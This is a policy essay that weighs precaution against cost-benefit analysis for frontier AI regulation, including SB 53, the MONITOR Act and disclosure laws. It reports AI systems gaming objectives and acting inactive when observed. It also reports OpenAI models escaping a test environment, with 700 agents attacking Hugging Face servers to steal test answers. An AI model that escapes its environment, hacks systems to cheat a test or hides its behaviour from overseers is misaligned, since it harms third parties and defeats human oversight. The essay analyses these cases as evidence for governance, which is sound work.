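Sunstein developed a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When the worst case is catastrophic, he argues, regulators should take special measures against it even if they cannot say how likely it is. They should treat these measures as insurance, weighing the cost and checking whether the measures create catastrophic risks themselves. Although Sunstein attacks strong precaution, this position is close to Gardiner's and Steel's. All three would act against a realistic catastrophe without reliable probabilities, but not at any cost. Their disagreement with someone who opposes an AI rule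 may therefore be less about the principle than about which catastrophes are realistic and how the rule would affect them.

### Risks that nobody can quantify

Two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the law professor Matthew Tokson applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also said that extinction caused by AI would be so unlike any earlier event that history offers no basis for estimating its probability.

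Tokson replies that their principle about freedom would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have also acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. He concedes that AI's risks are more uncertain than any of these, but considers this a reason for maximin. If a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe and regulation reduces it, he thinks governments should regulate without waiting to quantify the costs and benefits. He called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

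The word "nontrivial" serves the same purpose as Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. To show that the risk meets this standard, Tokson cites a survey and writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that between 38% and 51% put the chance that high, depending on the wording of the question. "A majority" therefore fits only the top of that range, and expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its effects. Still, it would be odd to call a risk trivial when more than a third of the researchers surveyed put it at 10% or more.

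Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk by dividing it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Someone would have to build AI that surpasses humans in general ability, the AI would have to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and it would then have to displace humanity. He finds partial precedents for each step. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data because that was quickest, and another learned to appear inactive when researchers were watching. The precedent for displacement is that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

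These precedents make the scenario easier to understand, but they do little to narrow the estimate of its probability. If someone puts each of the three steps at between 10% and 90%, the probability of all three could range from 0.1% to 73%. The examples of misbehaving systems show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would occur in a far more capable system.

Tokson's two arguments are also in tension. Maximin ignores probabilities, so a government has less reason to use it if experts can estimate the probability of extinction well. But if they can't, their estimates are weak support for calling the risk nontrivial. The most defensible position is that the estimates may be good enough to show that the risk isn't negligible, but too rough to weigh precisely against the costs of a rule.

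Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that every published probability is meaningless, it doesn't follow that the danger is small. A regulator who accepted their argument would still have to decide what to do without probabilities, which is the situation Gardiner had in mind.

Tokson allows that a rule might be unjustified if the benefits it blocked outweighed the harms, but his argument is incomplete because he does not consider whether regulation could cause a different catastrophe. This omission may not matter much for a bill that requires basic safety measures, which would slow developers only a little. It matters more for a rule that could keep a model off the market.

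### Who has to make the case

In late 2026, the US debate turned to such rules, and two proposals placed the burden of proof on opposite sides. One came from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. He cited researchers and developers losing control of AI agents as early signs of danger. He announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

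Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a "full-on licensing regime". A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee it, independent organisations would check the models, and stronger state laws would remain in force. This is the strong form of precaution, since a model stays off the market unless its developer satisfies the regulator.

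The evidence a regulator accepts determines how strict such a system is. Most models would probably pass if developers only had to submit results from a fixed list of tests, but none would pass if developers had to prove that a model could not cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows how to prove that. Zoe Lofgren objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that developers had no standardised test for critical harm. Her objection would be stronger against a law that required them to pass one.

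The other proposal came from the AI company Anthropic, which had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

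The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. If the evidence was inconclusive, the model would stay on the market.

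The draft is still compatible with the weak form of precaution, because the government could act before anyone was hurt. But its requirement that a risk be imminent is poorly suited to preventing irreversible harm. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge. That may be fast enough to stop a company from selling access to a model, but it would be too late if the model had already copied itself outside the company or if anyone could download its weights.

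The draft also directs the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In terms of the loss table, a judge would be instructed to weigh the losses from regulating but not those from waiting. The omission may matter less in practice than Calvin fears, since the government's whole case would be about the harm of leaving the model available, but the wording still favours the developer.

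One reason to make the government prove its case is that an official who can refuse a licence can use that power to punish a company for its politics or to favour a competitor. A court can check this abuse. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, thinks it reads like the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

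The US government already exercises some of this power without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July 2026 Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this practice. A statute that listed the grounds for refusal and let developers appeal could also protect them better than informal requests do.

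Neither proposal was close to becoming law in early December. The MONITOR Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, and Schiff would then have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's text had not been introduced. After the leak, the company called the part that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that on 7 December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the document as something short of a formal bill. Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself, and that his team had gone beyond its task.

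Legislators could also combine the two approaches, for example by letting an official halt a release at once on reasonable grounds and requiring the government to justify the order in court within days. Uncertainty about the risk would then count against the developer only briefly, before the burden of proof passed to the government. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, contains one part of such a system. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

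The same draft would have government evaluators test models both before companies use them internally and before release. Approval at release, as in the MONITOR Act, may come too late if a model can escape while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. But intervening earlier also slows the developer's own research, which strengthens the objection that a careless rival could get ahead.

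## The case for weighing expected costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis, unlike maximin, takes the probability of a harm into account. Under this approach, a government should regulate when doing so would reduce expected harm by more than it costs. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% annual chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion a year.

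### The break-even probability

Call the harm H, its annual probability p, the proportion by which a rule reduces that probability r, and the rule's annual cost C. The rule prevents expected harm of p × r × H a year, so it is worth adopting when that amount is larger than C. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = C / (rH)

Suppose a rule costs $20 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 trillion loss by 20%. The rule breaks even if the chance of that loss without it is 1% a year ($20 billion divided by 20% of $10 trillion). That threshold is higher than it may sound, because a 1% annual chance adds up to about 10% over a decade and 26% over thirty years.

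The table shows the break-even probability for the same $20 billion rule with other values of r and H.

| | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion | Harm of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule cuts the risk by 2% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Rule cuts the risk by 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Rule cuts the risk by 50% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Halving r has the same effect as halving H, so the result depends most on whichever is more uncertain. For extinction, H depends on which losses people count. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and the break-even probability for the example rule falls from 1% to about 0.003% a year.

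If a rule doesn't work, though, r is zero, and the rule can't be justified however large H is or however likely the harm. If the rule gives the lead to a careless rival, r could be negative. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) treat whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost as the central question for AI rules. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers towards a pandemic pathogen similar to those chatbots gave in a widely reported study, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more than controls on models. Later uplift studies have weakened the comparison with Wikipedia, but people who propose a rule still need to estimate r, and they usually have less evidence about it than about the danger.

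### Why no fixed level of confidence follows

Suppose officials put the annual chance of the $10 trillion loss at 0.5%, and they are considering three measures.

| Measure | Annual cost | Cut in risk | Expected harm prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report accidents | $100 million | 1% | $500 million | 0.1% |
| Mandatory safeguards | $20 billion | 20% | $10 billion | 1% |
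| Halt to development | $500 billion | 80% | $40 billion | 6.25% |

The reporting duty prevents expected harm worth five times its cost, while the other two measures cost more than they save. The evidence about the danger is the same in all three cases. A government that required the harm to be more likely than not, the standard in civil courts, would reject even the reporting duty.

*Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, misses this point. It proposes that legislators follow the steps that US agencies use for regulatory analysis, and the first step is to demonstrate that a problem exists and is "substantial and typically systemic". That is a sensible test for an expensive rule against a common harm such as biased facial recognition. But if legislators applied it to every measure, they would reject cheap protection against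 harms that haven't happened yet, even when the expected benefits far exceeded the costs.

### What US agencies have to do

For decades, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. Their main guidance is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023, but the Trump administration restored the 2003 text in January 2025 (Robinson, 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*).

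The 2003 circular requires agencies to consider benefits that they can't express in dollars. Agencies should quantify these in other units where possible, such as the number of accidents avoided, and otherwise describe them. When the unquantified effects are likely to be important, the circular calls for a "threshold" or break-even analysis, in which the agency works out how large the unquantified benefits would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) describes this as a way for analysts to help with what is ultimately a value judgement by the president and the president's appointees.

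An agency considering an AI rule could solve the formula for whichever input it lacked. If it put the annual probability at 0.5% but could not value the harm, the $20 billion rule would break even at $20 trillion in harm. Officials would then have to judge whether the catastrophe they feared was worse than that, which is easier than pricing it exactly.

The circular's discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits, also affects the answer. The 2003 version uses annual rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 draft proposed 1.7%. Preventing a $10 trillion loss thirty years from now is worth $1.3 trillion today at 7%, $4.1 trillion at 3% and $6 trillion at 1.7%. A distant danger could therefore need to be more than four times as probable to justify a rule at 7% as at 1.7%. Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed the draft for the government, thought 1.7% was falsely precise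 and probably too low, and suggested 3% with alternatives on either side (Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

Agencies often fall short of this guidance. Robinson notes that some analyses of major rules do not quantify benefits. The circular binds agencies, not Congress, so legislators could pass a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act without estimating its costs and benefits.

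### Economic models of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies cost-benefit reasoning to the whole economy. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in lost activity to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones asks whether similar spending to reduce it would be worthwhile.

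In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending on safety until the expected years of life another dollar would buy are worth less than the consumption it would buy. The baseline assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible part. The baseline also values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

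On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the reducible risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
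| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

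These percentages are too high for the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, which measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. This inflates the benefit tenfold relative to the cost.

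When the units match and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. If the calculation also counts one future generation, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Jones's simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well.

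Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher, the spending is more effective or the calculation gives some weight to future people. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions weren't limited to the next ten years. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of money removes, so Jones tries almost every value from useless to nearly perfect.

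Jones (2024) asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for very fast growth. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the growth is worth the risk in that model only if people have "near-log utility" or expect AI to lengthen their lives greatly. With log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich someone already is. The 2025 model instead assumes that the benefit of extra income shrinks so fast that well-being has an upper limit. On its figures, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of today's consumption, and unlimited wealth would raise that only to 5.5. A person with those preferences would refuse a gamble for unlimited wealth if the chance of dying were above 18%. Doubling their remaining years of life could justify a risk of up to 50%.

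The case for accepting AI risk also depends on the alternative. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends the 2024 model, allows the economy to grow without advanced AI and lets society pause deployment to work on safety. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risk, because refusing AI no longer means giving up all growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whom Jones cites, suggest that faster growth could sometimes reduce risk by making society rich enough to afford protection sooner. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that in a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, where society learns about harms over time, the best course may be to adopt a technology gradually.

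### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a usable one. They consider three ways to estimate it. Induction from past cases, which insurers use for car crashes, fails because extinction by AI has no precedent. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike deductively, from physics and counts of asteroids, but no comparable theory describes how AI would cause extinction. The third way is subjective judgement. Forecasters can prove their skill on events that happen often, but a good record on elections doesn't show whether they can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

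Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups together.

A government may not need to settle that disagreement. The two estimates come to about 0.04% and 0.005% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. If the $20 billion rule cut the risk by 20%, the break-even probability would be about 0.003% with H as the value of American lives, so either estimate would justify the rule. If it cut the risk by only 2%, the break-even probability would be about 0.03%, and only the experts' estimate would justify it. Better evidence about how much the rule would cut the risk could therefore be more useful than another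 survey on the probability of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that if nobody can tell a 1% probability from 0.01%, nobody can tell whether the true figure is above 0.003%. When H is in the quadrillions, the threshold is so low that almost any frightening story might seem to meet it. Break-even analysis shows how likely someone must think the harm is to support a rule, but it gives no reason to think the harm is that likely.

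Decision theorists have developed methods for choosing when a probability is known only to lie within a range. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision maker should calculate each option's expected result under every plausible probability, then choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the annual chance of the $10 trillion loss lies between 0.1% and 2%. At 2%, waiting has an expected loss of $200 billion. The example rule reduces that loss to $160 billion and costs $20 billion, for a total of $180 billion, so by this method the government should regulate. A less cautious version takes a weighted average of the two ends of the range. A government using it would adopt the rule if it gave the high end a weight of at least about 47%.

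Both methods still depend on the probabilities, and the rule would fail under both if the top of the range were 0.5%. Someone has to set that range, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to its endpoints as much as to a single number. The objection is strongest against expensive rules whose justification depends on an exact estimate of extinction risk. They favour policies that would help across a range of estimates, including very low ones, and a cheap reporting duty could meet that test.

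### When expected loss has no limit

A different problem is that expected loss can be unbounded when a danger is "fat-tailed", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). For example, if there were a 1% annual chance of losing $10 trillion, a 0.5% chance of losing $20 trillion, a 0.25% chance of losing $40 trillion, and so on forever, each possibility would add $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total would have no limit.

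In Weitzman's model, the tail is fat because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes. The model also assumes that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger slightly. The same reasoning would apply to AI if people knew as little about its worst outcomes. The break-even probability would fall to zero, and any rule that reduced the risk at all would be justified. But if regulation also carried a fat-tailed risk, such as a careless rival taking the lead, both options would have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses couldn't show which option was better.

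William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value people place on avoiding ruin has no upper limit. If either condition fails, expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. People don't behave as if avoiding ruin had infinite value, since they accept small risks of death every day for minor conveniences.

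Nordhaus's reply works well for AI as long as governments value extinction by the lives it would end. If losses in the example can't exceed $3.4 quadrillion, the series stops after nine steps and the expected loss is about $900 billion a year. A government can compare even a loss that large with the cost of a rule. Weitzman also needed a limit to get finite answers, and he warned that the results depended heavily on that limit. In the example, counting only the first possibility would give an expected loss of $100 billion a year, a ninth of the $900 billion.

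Counting everyone who might ever live would raise the limit so far that it would hardly constrain anything. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that, on this reasoning, governments should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the value of future generations.

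### Who bears the harm and who bears the cost

A rule can pass a cost-benefit test while making many people worse off, because the test adds up everyone's gains and losses. Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic would protect people who have never used a chatbot. Developers would pay for the safeguards at first, but they might recover the money by charging customers more or paying workers less. If the safeguards delayed a medical product, the health of patients waiting for it could suffer.

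Companies can also be expected to do too little on their own because others suffer much of the harm from the risks they take. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a $10 trillion loss. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so for them H is $1 trillion. They would pay for the $20 billion safeguards only if the annual chance of disaster reached 10%, but for society the safeguards are worthwhile at 1%. Jones thinks AI companies impose "huge externalities", meaning costs or benefits that fall on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

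Focusing on one country creates a similar gap. The 2003 circular tells agencies to focus on how a rule affects US citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the main calculation for a rule that lowered the risk of human extinction would leave out most of the lives the rule protected. If every country did the same, each might reject a rule that was worthwhile for all of them together.

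Economists disagree about whether to build fairness into the cost-benefit calculation itself. The 2023 draft of the circular encouraged agencies to consider giving more weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes. Cordes objected that a weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule produces more than it costs and whether it treats people fairly, and that the choice of weights is inherently subjective. Kenkel, another economist who commented on the draft, said its treatment of distribution departed from standard practice. Cordes would prefer that agencies publish the unweighted total, show separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to politicians. For AI rules, this breakdown would at least show when a small group bore the costs of everyone's safety, or when a company's customers benefited while others bore the risk. But Robinson finds that agencies often omit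 this analysis, although the guidance already asks for it.

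## The case for rules that produce evidence

Estimating the costs and benefits of an AI rule takes information that developers often have and governments lack. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin by requiring developers to produce and share this information. Even where limited knowledge justifies postponing substantive rules, they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, because the less a government knows about the risks, the more it can learn by requiring developers to test, document and report.

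Governments can require developers to report serious incidents without first settling which risks are real. The same rule would cover a fraud, a cyberattack or an escaped AI agent, so people who disagree about the dangers of AI can support it for different reasons.

### Why evidence stays scarce without a law

The argument starts with the information that AI companies hold but don't disclose. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index graded fourteen of these companies on how much they disclose. Most scored poorly on explaining how they reduce risks, and they disclosed least about how people used their models after release.

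Disclosure can also hurt the company in court. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which Ford lost after discussing the danger internally. Evidence of danger therefore stays scarce until a law requires it, and a government that wants the evidence before passing any law may wait indefinitely.

This somewhat overstates the problem, since developers have volunteered a good deal of bad news. OpenAI and Google published their 2025 warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks before any US state required them to. But a company that discloses risks voluntarily can stop whenever disclosure would hurt its business.

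Requiring companies to keep records doesn't solve the whole problem either, because a company can avoid a damaging record by never running the test that would create it. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company with few documents would look careless, so thorough testing would help a company in court.

### The fifteen goals

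Casper and colleagues propose fifteen regulatory goals, which the table groups by the information each would yield.

| What people would learn | Goals |
|---|---|
| Which advanced models exist and what they are for | Registration of models; documents on intended uses and basic facts such as scale; reports on computing power |
| What could go wrong | Risk assessments by the developer; risk assessments by independent outsiders |
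| What the developer does about it | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| What happens in use | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the documents are any good | Government AI institutes; access to the documents, with a redacted version for the public; comparison of documents in court |

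Most of these goals would require developers to disclose their practices but not to change them. For example, developers would have to document whether they could shut down their models, but a developer with no shutdown procedure could comply by saying so. Labels on AI-generated content are a partial exception because they change the product.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions. The European Union fully met nine of the goals and partly met five. The United States fully met only one, by having a government AI institute. None of the seven let courts compare developers' documents, a measure meant to stop companies from producing empty ones.

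### How far the two camps agree

The academics who asked for a high evidentiary standard in 2024 came close to this position in a July 2025 journal article. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They wanted developers and testers to publish the conditions of each test, including whether the testers were paid by the developer, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to report bad results. They also noted the lack of precise standards for who must report an AI incident, what counts as one and who should be told.

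The academics go further than Casper and colleagues on outside research. To find out whether a model would help with a crime, researchers often have to bypass its safeguards. This breaks most developers' terms of service and can lead to a ban or legal action. The academics want a "safe harbour", a law that would protect researchers who do this in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Casper and colleagues would require developers only to document whether they offer such protection.

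Casper and colleagues are stricter than the academics on testing. They would let governments require developers to assess risks and have an independent outsider assess them too, while the academics talk about giving developers incentives to test. The academics also put more weight on marginal risk.

The older disagreement about how much evidence binding limits should require matters less while both camps want to collect much the same information. It will matter again once they have that information, unless they agree in advance how to respond to particular findings, as the academics now suggest.

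### From recommendation to state law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, called its approach "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents would help officials check it. The report endorsed no particular bill. In July 2025, Scott Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

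SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework that states which capabilities they would treat as dangerous and how they would reduce the risk. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they must review the framework every year and publish changes within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and says what part outsiders played in them (Goodwin, 2025). Developers must follow their own frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

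Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be especially valuable because developers increasingly use unreleased models to automate AI research, and customers and most outside testers can't see those models. But in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what such reports should contain. They propose that the reports cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

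New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on published frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares these laws with California's. New York's RAISE Act covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

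The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

| Measure | What the developer reveals | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | Since January 2026 |
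| | Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months |
| | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety framework | The public | From January 2027 |
| | Critical safety incidents | The state | Within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Safety framework | The public | From January 2027 |
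| | Evidence for an independent audit | An auditor | Every year from 2028 |
| White House commitments | Evidence for an outside audit | An auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The White House's minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place first.

### A hack that nobody had to report

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. It emerged that the models had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, 700 AI agents took part in the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

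At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, so the year's most influential evidence about loss of control did not come through the system California had built to collect it.

The cause is how the law defines a critical safety incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, and LawAI notes that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarizes the fourth as covering a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. That sounds close to what happened, but LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the duty to report.

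If officials read the definition narrowly, they will hear about few near misses, so a lack of reports to the Office of Emergency Services will be weak evidence of safety.

OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that companies will report serious incidents without a law, because this incident had a victim outside the company, which would have made it hard to hide. Fewer people would know about a model that escaped a test and attacked only its developer's own systems. In August, after the incident, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

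### What the public documents revealed

SB 53's public duties have been more productive. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In its framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released such a model, apparently without those safeguards (Fortune (2026)).

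In September it accused OpenAI of at least three violations in all. OpenAI had published a new framework in May, promising to rate each model from one to three on four risks, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing those ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI assessed both models under an older internal framework, rating Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

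Even if OpenAI is right about the law, these cases support part of Casper and colleagues' argument. The Midas Project could identify a missing assessment because OpenAI had to publish what it intended to assess. But finding that gap didn't show anyone outside OpenAI how likely Astra was to escape control.

The results of the confidential reports are harder to judge. According to CalMatters (2025), the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first report on critical safety incidents until 2027. Until then, people outside government can't tell whether officials have learned anything from the confidential reports.

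### Companies choose what to measure

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said of SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. This gives a company a reason to promise little. OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by naming four risks and three levels. A vaguer framework would have been easier to comply with and harder to check.

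California's experience with another disclosure law suggests this worry is realistic. AB 2013, which took effect at the same time as SB 53, requires companies to describe the data they use to train AI. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the academics' articles, had hoped it would add to the transparency SB 53 provided. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI responded with a short document of general statements, such as that it also used synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief text to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini chatbot. Someone who read either document would still know little about what was in the data.

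Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a reasonable case for leaving companies this freedom. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a law that dictated technical requirements would leave less room for experiment. Disclosure can supply the information for better rules later. This argument is persuasive about how to test a model, since a method written into law could soon be obsolete, but less so about which questions a company must answer. A law could require every large developer to report on loss of control and let each choose its method, as long as it published the method and the result. Readers could then see how thoroughly each developer had tested.

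In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) go further and call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Standard measures would make it possible to compare companies, as Casper and colleagues want courts to do.

### Who reads the reports

Reports that nobody reads or checks give companies little reason to be careful. The public can't obtain SB 53's incident reports through records requests. State officials may share them with the governor, legislators and the federal government, but CalMatters notes that legislators may receive versions that omit what companies call trade secrets. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report on a security flaw could help attackers and a company may be franker in private. But Casper and colleagues' mechanism depends on outside scrutiny, and when reports are confidential,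 that scrutiny depends on officials having the time and expertise to question them.

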